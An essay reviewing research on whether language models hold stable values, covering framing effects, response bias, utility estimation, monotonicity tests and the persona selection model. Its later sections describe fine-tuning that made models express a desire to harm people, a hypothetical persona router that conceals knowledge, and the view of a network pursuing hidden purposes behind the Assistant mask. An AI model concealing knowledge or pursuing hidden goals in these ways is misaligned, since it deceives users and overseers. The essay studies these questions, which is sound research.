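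Suppose a model has a stance of 0.4, a susceptibility of 0.6 and a decisiveness of 0.2. If "yes" endorses breaking the rule and the frame favours "yes", z is (0.4 + 0.6)/0.2 = 5, and the model answers "yes" 99% of the time. If the frame instead pushes against breaking the rule, z is (0.4 − 0.6)/0.2 = −1, and the model endorses breaking it only 27% of the time. Its usual answer reverses even though its stance is still 0.4. The table gives the results for other stances, with the same susceptibility and decisiveness.

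| Stance | Endorses when the frame pushes towards breaking the rule | Endorses when the frame pushes against it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 82% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 99% | 27% | 63% |
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| −0.4 | 73% | 1% | 37% |
| −0.9 | 18% | 0.1% | 9% |

A model with a stance of 0.4 and a model with no stance both reverse their answers, so we have to average over the two frames to tell them apart. According to the equation, the average is above 50% whenever the stance is positive and below 50% whenever it is negative. The example is somewhat extreme, since the larger susceptibilities that Huang estimated with confidence were around 0.4. But a susceptibility of 0.4 still reverses the answers of a model with a stance of 0.2, from 95% endorsement to 27%.

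The equation also implies that frames should reverse answers mainly on dilemmas where the model is close to balanced, and Huang found this pattern. But being close to balanced was not enough to make a model follow the frame. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was close to balanced on all 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and had its pull of 0.70 towards "no". GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to balanced on 17, yet the word moved it by only 0.03.

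A stance in favour, combined with a strong pull towards "disagree", could also explain why US commercial models usually agreed with neither statement about the repairman robbing the store. But someone who thinks the robbery is permissible but not required would also agree with neither, without any response bias. Huang's method has a similar weakness, because it treats "approve" and "oppose" as exact opposites, but a model with no opinion might say "no" to both. Huang gives two reasons to doubt this explains the results. The pull largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", and models that could answer in their own words nearly always took a side.

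### Letting models answer in their own words

The best evidence that the models have a stance despite their unstable answers comes from those free-text responses. Huang showed the models a story and the two courses of action, without labels or answer options, and asked what they would do. Two models from different families then judged which course each response chose. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of cases, and in those cases they always agreed on which course it was.

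Huang then compared three estimates of each model's stance, taken from its free text, its numerical ratings and its yes-or-no answers averaged over opposite forms of the question. Across the dilemmas, the free-text estimates had a median correlation of 0.87 with each of the other two. The measurement account predicts this agreement. If the format had determined the answers, there would be no reason to expect such different formats to produce nearly the same ranking of the dilemmas.

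The agreement shows that the answers depend on something in the stories as well as on the format, but it doesn't show that the models would judge a new case in the same way. Huang never changed the stories, and the models had probably seen some of these well-known dilemmas in training. A model could respond consistently to each of the 20 stories without having a general value that explains its responses.

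Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, got less encouraging results from generated text. They asked models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and compared three ways of reading the answer: the probability of each option's label, the probability of the whole answer, and the text the model wrote. All three were sensitive to the style of the prompt and to the order and labels of the options. The studies used different models and questions. Another important difference is that Huang's models saw no labels, while Shen and colleagues' models had to pick from labelled options, so their written answers could have the same biases.

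Reasoning before answering also reduces some of these effects. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned first, its combined pull towards "no" and the last option fell from 0.91 to 0.21. In the newer Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect, but the effect of the word "no" remained. A researcher who requests reasoning may not get any, since Sonnet 4.6 produced none on 96.5% of calls at the low setting.

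### Whether human questionnaires are valid for models

A test with no response bias might still lack construct validity, which means it does not measure the trait or value it is meant to measure. Evidence that a test has construct validity for people is not enough to establish that it has construct validity for language models.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, examined tests closer to moral values. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral concerns such as fairness and respect for authority. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as the 150 people who took both versions. Some models were much less consistent when they reversed the order of the answer options, which doesn't change the content of the question. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1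 8B kept 28% on the racism test.

Jung and colleagues also checked whether scores on different tests were related as theory and studies of people suggest. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), and models that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). The negative correlation is some evidence that a general tendency to agree doesn't fully explain the scores. With only 17 models, though, correlations of this size are weak evidence, and the scores did not match the models' behaviour in related practical tasks.

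Another check is whether a questionnaire measures different traits separately. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents and found that, on average, 67% of subscale pairs gave results too similar to distinguish statistically, compared with 4 of 12 pairs in people. A shared response bias could cause this overlap, since it moves the answers on several subscales together.

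Models can also give consistent answers because they recognise what a question is testing. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked for structure within each model's answers rather than comparing models with each other. They gave eight open-weight models questionnaires about values and personality, and averaged the scores over both directions of the answer scale. The value or trait an item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variation in scores on the values questionnaire and 49% on the personality questionnaire, compared with 23% and 9% expected by chance. Taken alone, these results seem to be good evidence that the individual models have values and traits.

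Song and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to obvious clues in the items. An item about having a forgiving nature is plainly about agreeableness. They rewrote all the items to make their purpose less obvious, replacing "is talkative", for instance, with a description of someone who keeps conversations going when everyone else has run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation that the traits explained fell from 49% to 24%, with declines in all eight models. On the values questionnaire it fell only from 53% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance.

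The personality result suggests that much of the apparent structure came from the models recognising the trait, but it does not prove this, because the rewritten items may also be worse measures of the trait, for people as well as models. On the values questionnaire, most of the structure survived. This could mean that the models have something like the values in question, or that the rewritten items were still too easy to recognise. The models recognised the value behind an item only slightly less often after the rewriting.

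Balanced keying cannot correct for socially desirable answers. A model that has learned to present itself as agreeable will agree that it is forgiving and disagree that it starts quarrels, and both answers will count towards the trait in the equation that Meyer and colleagues use. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Salecha and colleagues, who found that models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items. Salecha and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were detecting the test.

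### Comparing noise with differences between models

Researchers also use surveys to place models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which arranges countries along two dimensions according to their people's values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* examines how precise these positions are. For each of 12 models and ten survey questions, the researchers measured how much the answers varied across repeated runs and across 30 versions of the instructions. In 49 of the 117 pairs of models and questions that they could score, the sum of these two kinds of noise was larger than the spread between the models' average answers, which a cultural comparison depends on.

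Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Yet all ten models that answered enough questions to have a position fell in the half of the map associated with self-expression rather than concern with physical and economic security. The survey showed this broad tendency under neutral instructions, but many of the finer differences between models were too noisy to trust.

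Like the bias share, this ratio is limited because it depends on how much the models differ from each other. It would rise if their average answers became more alike, even if each model stayed as steady as before. A low ratio can also be misleading. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the median ratio was only 0.57, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under 25 of 29 alternative instructions. Most of these changes must have been small, since the standard deviation of its answers was 1.23 on a ten-point scale. Counting every change as a reversal would make the model look far less stable than it was.

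In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared form and content more directly. They had 13 small open-weight models answer personality questionnaires as five different characters, and varied the wording of the character descriptions, items and instructions, as well as the symbols for the answer options. In most models, changing the instructions or the symbols, for example from 1–5 to A–E, moved the answers further than rewording the item or the character description. On many items, these supposedly irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation than the choice of character did. Character had a stronger effect in larger models, but form outweighed it on some items even at 14 billion parameters, the largest size in the study. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the five characters may not have differed much on the traits in question, which would make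 form look more influential by comparison.

### Instruments designed for models

Meyer and colleagues suggest building tests for models instead of borrowing them from psychology. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how moral, exciting or concrete each word was, and collected 74.9 million ratings. They divided the variation in the ratings into four parts: agreement between the models about a word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular response to each word, and noise.

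On average, the models' particular responses to words accounted for 16.9% of the variation. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 scales than from other models' unusual ratings. This is evidence that at least some differences between models are more than response bias and noise. On the morality scale, though, a substantial part of the variation came from the models' general leanings.

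Kriegmair and Wulff repeated each rating five times but did not test whether the pattern survives rewording, so they showed that it is repeatable but not that it is stable under framing. Rating "theft" as immoral is also not the same as having a value. A model might give that rating because it knows how people use the word, and still help a user steal.

Writing new questions for models does not guarantee validity either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used a questionnaire designed for language models, but still found that the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behavior.

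## Stable preferences behind noisy answers

Even a well-designed question may get different answers from a model whose preference never changes. The hidden-preference account attributes this to noise between the preference and the answer. Psychologists have modelled human choices this way for about a century.

### How a fixed preference gives both answers

The best-known version for language models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They give each outcome a utility, a number such that higher numbers predict which outcome a model will choose. In their random-utility model, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean, μ, with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the variation is normally distributed and independent for the two outcomes, the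 probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose x's mean utility is 0.5 higher than y's, and both have a spread of 0.5. The denominator is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, so P = Φ(0.71), or 76%. About a quarter of the answers favor y, even though the preference for x is fixed. The table shows the results for other gaps, with both spreads kept at 0.5.

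| Gap between the means | Chooses the preferred outcome | Two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 36% |
| 1 | 92% | 14% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.5% |

On this account, flips should be common when two outcomes are close and rare when they are far apart. Asking repeatedly should also make the preference easy to find. With a gap of 0.5, a majority of 20 independent answers would favour the preferred outcome about 99% of the time.

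### Evidence from 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which they would prefer. For each pair they collected ten answers in each order. They asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favouring those where the preference looked close or that involved outcomes they had rarely tested. From the answers they estimated a mean and a spread for every outcome, and used these to predict choices on pairs they had held back.

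The predictions for GPT-4o were right 92.0% of the time. When the researchers applied the same method to a simulated respondent that chose at random, accuracy was 50.3%. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. More capable models generally had more predictable choices and fewer cycles. Although the models are old, these results are strong evidence against the crudest version of the no-values account, on which a model's answers are arbitrary.

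The method can also reveal preferences that contradict a model's direct answers. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices between outcomes involving different numbers of lives to calculate that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If asked directly, GPT-4o may answer that it doesn't rank nationalities.

Ratios like this can make a modest preference look extreme. The researchers assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives: U = a ln N + b. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries and the Japanese outcome has a utility 0.46 higher when the numbers are equal. The exchange rate is then e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten American lives to one Japanese life. But if each utility has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 74% of the time.

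To see whether the utilities depended on wording, the team repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with different versions of the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels from A and B to pairs such as Red and Blue, and rephrased "Which option do you prefer?" as "Which of these choices would you select?" They also placed the questions after long passages about software engineering. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. The method can still detect large changes. When a language model answered as Bernie Sanders and then as Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities had a correlation of only 0.13.

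Even if two wordings produced normally distributed utilities with a correlation of 0.95, they would rank about 10% of pairs in opposite orders. Most of the correlation would come from easy comparisons, such as between an asteroid impact and a free kayak. The rewordings were also mild. None replaced "he should" with "he should not" or retold a story from another person's point of view, the kinds of change that have changed models' answers most in other studies.

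### When averaging recovers a preference

If framing pushes answers in different directions, averaging over many differently worded prompts should cancel the pushes and leave the preference. Suppose a model prefers x by 0.5, and wording shifts this gap with a standard deviation of 0.8. About 27% of wordings will then reverse the preference, and repeating one of them only measures the wrong answer more precisely. Averaging the gap over 16 randomly chosen wordings reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 and the chance of getting the wrong sign to about 0.6%.

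Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers for each pair, all using one wording. Averaging these answers therefore removes the effect of order and the randomness of sampling, but not the effect of wording. The spreads they fitted measure how much a model's answers vary under one prompt, and the answers may vary much more across prompts.

Averaging also fails when all the wordings shift the answers in the same direction, as they might if each one triggers the same response bias. And it produces a number even when the model has no preference. A better check is to estimate the preference from half of the wordings and see whether it predicts the answers to the other half. If it does, something other than the individual wordings is influencing the answers, though it could still be a bias that all the wordings trigger.

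Averaging over order has another drawback. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. When the sum rose to $10,000 or fell to $1,000, it again chose based on the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always choosing A is a learned way of expressing indifference. They note that treating such answers as 50–50 makes a model's other choices easier to predict.

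It is plausible that the model is indifferent whenever order decides its answer, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A model with a slight preference for the car and a stronger habit of choosing A would give exactly the same answers as an indifferent model with that habit. Averaging those answers would give 50–50, hiding the preference. The better predictions show only that order effects are worth removing.

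### Extending the choices to new outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues raise a more basic objection, taken from philosophers, that utility functions are easy to find. Some utility function fits any finite set of choices that contains no cycles. The test on held-out pairs partly answers this, since random choices failed it. But the pairs were new combinations of the same 500 outcomes, and each outcome had its own mean and spread. The method does not connect the utility of receiving $5,000 to the utility of receiving $6,000. A model that had memorised an arbitrary ranking of 500 sentences would pass perfectly, and we would not want to call that ranking a system of values.

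A value should also explain choices about outcomes that were not on the list. If a model prefers a mild recession to some other misfortune, it should still prefer the recession if the recession is made milder. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with "ladders" of seven statements. Each ladder had an outcome from the earlier study as step 4, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of it, varying one property. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps in three ways, and the researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed every check.

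They then compared all seven steps of each ladder with 30 fixed statements on other subjects. They ran each pair 20 times, ten in each order, which makes 4,200 answers per ladder. For each ladder and comparison statement, they plotted a curve of how often the model chose each step over the statement. The curve should never fall from step 1 to step 7, because the model should not choose a better version of an outcome less often against the same statement. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve that never falls strictly monotone, even if it stays level between steps.

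When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the curves were strictly monotone. The results for the 16 model configurations ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Six models took the test with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Strictly monotone, reasoning off | Strictly monotone, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
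| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning greatly helped all three GPT models, made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and made GLM-4.5 worse. Size did not reliably predict performance, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions. This conflicts with the earlier finding that coherence grows with capability, though the two studies measured different kinds of coherence.

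The failures do not mean that the models ignored the steps. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple rule to 80% of the pairs in each ladder, which predicted the model's choice from the step number and the comparison statement. They tested the rule on the other 20% and measured its accuracy by AUC. This is the probability that the rule gives a higher score to a trial in which the model chose the ladder statement than to one in which it chose the rival. The average was 91.8%. When they shuffled the step numbers, it fell to 66.4%. (It stayed above 50% because some rivals are easier to beat than others, and the rule could still use that.)

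### What could make the curves fall

A defender of hidden preferences can correctly reply that strict monotonicity is a very demanding test of noisy answers. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a curve that passes, in which the model chooses the seven steps 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time, respectively. If these were a model's true probabilities and we estimated each one from 20 independent trials, the observed curve would pass only about 40% of the time. Independent noise could therefore produce the whole shortfall, even in a model whose preferences are perfectly ordered.

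But the trials were not independent in this way. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes most sampling randomness, and report that the models usually chose the same outcome in nearly every trial of a pair. Ordinary sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the falls.

A constant position bias cannot explain them either. Suppose a model needs a strong reason to choose option B. As the steps improve, the ladder statement first wins when it is option A, and later also wins as option B. Its average win rate over both orders goes from 0% to 50% to 100% and never falls. Only a bias that changed from one step to the next could make the curve fall.

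Ties matter more, and they can bias the score in either direction. The model may value some neighbouring steps equally, in which case their order is arbitrary and a fall between them means little. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although the 97.3% accuracy in direct comparisons suggests that most steps were easy to tell apart. Level curves also pass the test, so a model that always rejects all seven steps in favour of the same rival gets a perfect score without responding to the steps at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also notably flat average curves, so its score is probably inflated.

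The lowest score is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. It belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, for which the researchers used the model's answer probabilities instead of counting its choices. Exact probabilities are almost never equal, so even a drop from 50.1% to 50.0% counts as a failure. This model ranked second of the 16 on another measure, which is how closely a curve resembles the nearest one that never falls. Excluding this model, the average rate of strict monotonicity is 62.8%.

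Even after these allowances, the results are a problem for the simplest random-utility model. If the steps are evenly spaced and each outcome has the same independent noise in every comparison, 97.3% accuracy within ladders implies that neighbouring steps are far apart relative to the noise. That much noise should cause failures on only about one curve in ten, but the language models failed on about four in ten.

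The most likely explanation is that similar things are easier to compare. Anyone will take $11 over $10, but the same person may waver over whether either is worth more than a concert ticket. A more complicated random-utility model can account for this if similar outcomes share most of their noise, which then cancels when the language model compares them directly. The hidden-preference account then fits the results, but only with an assumption added after seeing them. The account would be more convincing if averaging over several paraphrases of each step removed most of the falls.

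Ajayi and colleagues reject noise as an explanation because the failures were uneven across subjects. Without reasoning, the models averaged 68% on life and species but only 38% on personal freedom. They argue that noise would affect every subject equally. This doesn't follow, because the random-utility model predicts more reversals when outcomes are closer in utility. The comparison also uses only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

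### Values that settle only some choices

The ladder results fit a model whose values are coherent at a coarse scale. The model generally favors better outcomes, but its choices do not reproduce the exact order of the steps. Such values could explain why it prefers a mild recession to a severe one, and either to a catastrophe, but they would not determine how severe a recession must be to be as bad as a given loss of religious freedom.

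One explanation, the hidden-preference account, is that the model has an exact trade-off between the two, which noise obscures. Another is that its preferences are incomplete, like those of the person who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20. If so, a small improvement in one option may not settle the choice. Someone who cannot choose between two careers may still be unable to if one offers an extra $100 a year. A model with incomplete preferences could choose step 5 over a rival and then choose the rival over step 6 without acting against any of its preferences.

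On both views, the falls should cluster where the ladder statement and its rival are closely matched. If a model often reversed itself between outcomes that were far apart, neither view would explain it well. Ajayi and colleagues had no human comparison group, so we do not know how many curves an ordinary person would get right, and it may be that nobody meets their standard of nearly 100%.

### Short answers and long ones

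A model's hidden preference should appear in every format it answers in. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested this on five families of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters). For short answers, they used 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which each of the two actions is linked to a set of values, such as honesty and courage for one and privacy for the other. They estimated a mean and a spread for each of 301 values with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. When a model chose an action, the values linked to it counted as the winning team, and their ratings rose.

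For long answers, the researchers asked the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on the values the models preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared. Preferences from the long answers correlated only weakly with those from the short answers. Preferences from 5 arguments also matched those from 10 or 20 rather poorly. Post-training only modestly improved the agreement between short and long answers.

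This is evidence against a single ranking of values behind both formats, at least in small models. Averaging over more than a thousand dilemmas should have removed much of the noise, but some would remain because many of the 301 values may appear in only a few dilemmas. Noise in two estimates lowers the correlation between them. If each had a reliability of 0.5, estimates of identical preferences would have a correlation of only 0.5. The long answers of one model, OLMo, were inconsistent even when the researchers repeated the same request, so estimates based on them could not have matched anything closely.

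The two formats may also measure different things. A writer might begin with privacy because it is the obvious issue in a story and still decide that honesty matters more. Huang found much better agreement between free text and short answers, but that study used newer models and compared verdicts on particular dilemmas, whereas Nair and Wang compared rankings of abstract values. A model could give the same verdicts in every format without having such a ranking.

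### The value core in 106 models

Zhang and colleagues make the broadest claim for stable values. They gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 contexts that varied conditions such as economic hardship and social pressure. They converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores on ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, security and benevolence. The scores of most leading models formed tight clusters at the edge of the human range or beyond it. Zhang and colleagues infer that these models have a concentrated "value core" around which their answers fluctuate.

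Tight clusters are weak evidence of a core, because averaging produces them too. If a model answered four-option questions at random, with the options scored from 0 to 1, its individual answers would have a standard deviation of 0.37, but its average score on a value measured by 50 questions would have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Its scores would cluster tightly even though it had no values. That cluster would lie near the middle of the scale, however, so the position of the real clusters is better evidence than their size.

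The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues compared how much each model's scores varied across contexts with how much scores varied among different people in each country. One Norwegian who answered the survey 625 times would presumably also vary less than Norwegians differ from one another. The clusters were not all tight, either. The spread for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.48, six times that of GPT-4.1.

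A shared response bias could explain some of the clusters' unusual position. If models tend to call things "very important", they will score highly on many values at once. The scoring makes this worse, because one answer can count towards several values. For example, saying that friends are very important raises a respondent's scores for both stimulation and conformity, which Schwartz's theory treats as conflicting.

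Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting each respondent's average from all ten scores. Zhang and colleagues evidently did not do so, since one of their five human groups is low on all ten values, which would be impossible after the subtraction. Another group, the "Dynamic Challengers", is very high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and is the closest human match for nine of the twelve leading models they list. The models may share those values, or they may tend to endorse values strongly in general. Their highest-scoring values differ somewhat, which a uniform bias would not explain, but bias could still explain most of their overall difference from the human average.

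The claim that answers vary around a stable centre has even less support. To show that answers vary, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji belonged with a tweet. Over five runs at a low temperature, the models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the tweets. Their most frequent answers were also often wrong, which the researchers took as a sign of a rigid internal tendency. But predicting a stranger's emoji is not a value judgement, and a model can be consistently wrong for simpler reasons. For example, a model that predicted a red heart for every tweet would give consistent answers that were usually wrong.

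## Answers drawn from a mixture of characters

Averaging many answers recovers a preference only if one respondent gave them all. If a preacher and a libertarian took turns filling in the same questionnaire, their average score would describe neither of them. On the persona account, researchers face this problem when they question a language model.

### How a prompt selects a speaker

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text written by people who disagree about many things. Working out who is writing and what that person thinks helps it predict what comes next. The same goes for characters in fiction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by a base model of Claude. In the story, Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible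 ending depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

The model has to infer what the speaker is like from the text so far, so every prompt is evidence about that. The same question is more likely to get a believer's answer if it is written in the style of a theology exam than in the style of a student newspaper.

Developers then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reward replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. On the persona account, this training makes the Assistant the default speaker and fills in its traits, but the model can still produce the other characters, and rewording a prompt could elicit one of them.

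### From simulators to superpositions

The pseudonymous writer janus gave an early and influential version of this idea in *Simulators* (2022). The essay distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network, from the simulacra, which are the characters and things it simulates. Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern both a thief and a police officer without sharing the aims of either. According to the essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to its own. If a network can write a convincing environmentalist and a convincing oil executive, we can't infer from either one what the network itself values, or whether it values anything.

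Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that a model does not settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object and the player tries to guess it. If the player gives up, the chatbot might say the object was a teapot, which fits all its earlier answers. When the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, such as a vase. It could not do this if it had chosen an object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application for teaching students how language models work.

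Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. At the start of a conversation, many characters fit the text, and each reply rules some out. They call the remaining characters a superposition. They deny that a base model has an authentic voice underneath these characters: "it is role-play all the way down". They concede that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes. Models that reason before they answer could do the same with a character.

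This picture is close to the no-values account, since nothing settles the answer before the model gives it. But on this picture each answer rules out some characters, so it should also affect the answers to later questions, including questions on other subjects, which the no-values account doesn't imply.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, looked for shifts in a model's expressed values that the prompt had not requested. They had a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answer questionnaires about personal and cultural values after short conversations about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. In other experiments, they wrote the questions as computer code or preceded them with a Wikipedia paragraph about a music genre. Conversation topic and text format each changed the scores on all ten personal values and all six cultural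 ones. C++ code lowered the scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction compared with an ordinary chat. The music paragraphs changed the scores on nine of the ten personal values and four of the six cultural ones.

These results show that irrelevant context can change a model's answers, but they do not show that a different character was answering. Three scores that fall together could also reflect a weaker tendency to agree. Kovač and colleagues shuffled the answer options 50 times, which controls for a preference for one position but not for a preference for strong agreement. They also asked every question separately, so the model never saw its other answers. The study therefore cannot show whether the answers within a conversation fit together as one character's answers would.

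### Evidence for the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave the idea its current form and name. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate diverse personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, we can predict much of a chatbot's behaviour by asking what sort of character the Assistant is.

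Much of the evidence for this view comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people, although the training examples contained nothing about this. A programmer who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so a model that has learned about characters might well generalise in this way. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, which a well-meaning programmer might also write.

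Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Researchers studying this effect in GPT-4o found an internal feature that strongly controlled the harmful behaviour and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned.

These findings are mostly about training, whereas framing instability is about prompts. Marks and colleagues cite one result that connects the two. Training data, instructions and examples in a conversation can all shift a model's activations along the same directions, which correspond to traits such as sycophancy. This makes it plausible that prompts change the character, but an instruction to be sycophantic is a much stronger influence than replacing "view" with "thoughts".

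The persona selection model can also explain too much. If a sensible answer counts as a good performance of the Assistant and a confused one as a bad performance, neither is evidence about whether a persona was involved. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions. Their best guess is that Haiku was combining two incompatible ideas about the Assistant, as an actor might after getting contradictory stage directions. A plain response bias of the kind Huang measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains the mistake just as well without a persona.

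### Where the Assistant gets its preferences

Two recent training experiments illustrate the link between characters and preferences. In one, described in *Story Imprinting*, researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about one person helping another. In one version, the helper's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, but the helper never said so and still gave good advice. After this training, the Assistant was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

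*Story Imprinting* (2026) also reports that the Assistant took on traits more readily from characters who resembled it. It copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, while a dismissive persona, produced by an instruction, copied dismissive characters more. This suggests that one network can learn different tendencies for different kinds of character, as the persona account requires. But the stories contained only humans, and it is not obvious why they should count as evidence about an AI assistant. The researchers note that their results may therefore conflict with the persona selection model. A looser version of that account, in which the network learns what helpful characters in general are like, would fit the results better.

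In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) built a persona into pretraining. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents. Each reflection commented on its document in the voice of a character who followed a written set of principles. The reflections appeared throughout pretraining for some models and only in its final stage for others. All the models then had the same post-training.

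On moral dilemmas not covered in training, the models trained on the reflections throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the persona, which suggests that post-training has to connect the Assistant to a character the model has already learned. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding. Their models are tiny by current standards, and we can't tell from a change in a model's priorities whether the new ones would stay the same if the dilemmas were reworded.

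### Whether anything besides the persona has preferences

The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant's values explain everything a chatbot does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature, which they call a shoggoth after a popular internet image, and it wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

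The router view falls between these, and holds that the network has a simple mechanism for choosing personas. Suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to speak as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and to switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would be lying, but the system as a whole would be concealing what it knows about the Olympics. A router could also produce unstable moral answers by switching characters, and the rule for switching would then be more stable than the answers.

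An "actor" persona might also be playing the Assistant, either faithfully or in a way that distorts the part to suit its own goals. Alternatively, the network might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, even though the Assistant itself does not intend this.

One experiment counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model prefers, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model gave its preferred outcome a substantially higher probability, whereas its base model typically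 gave each outcome about 50%.

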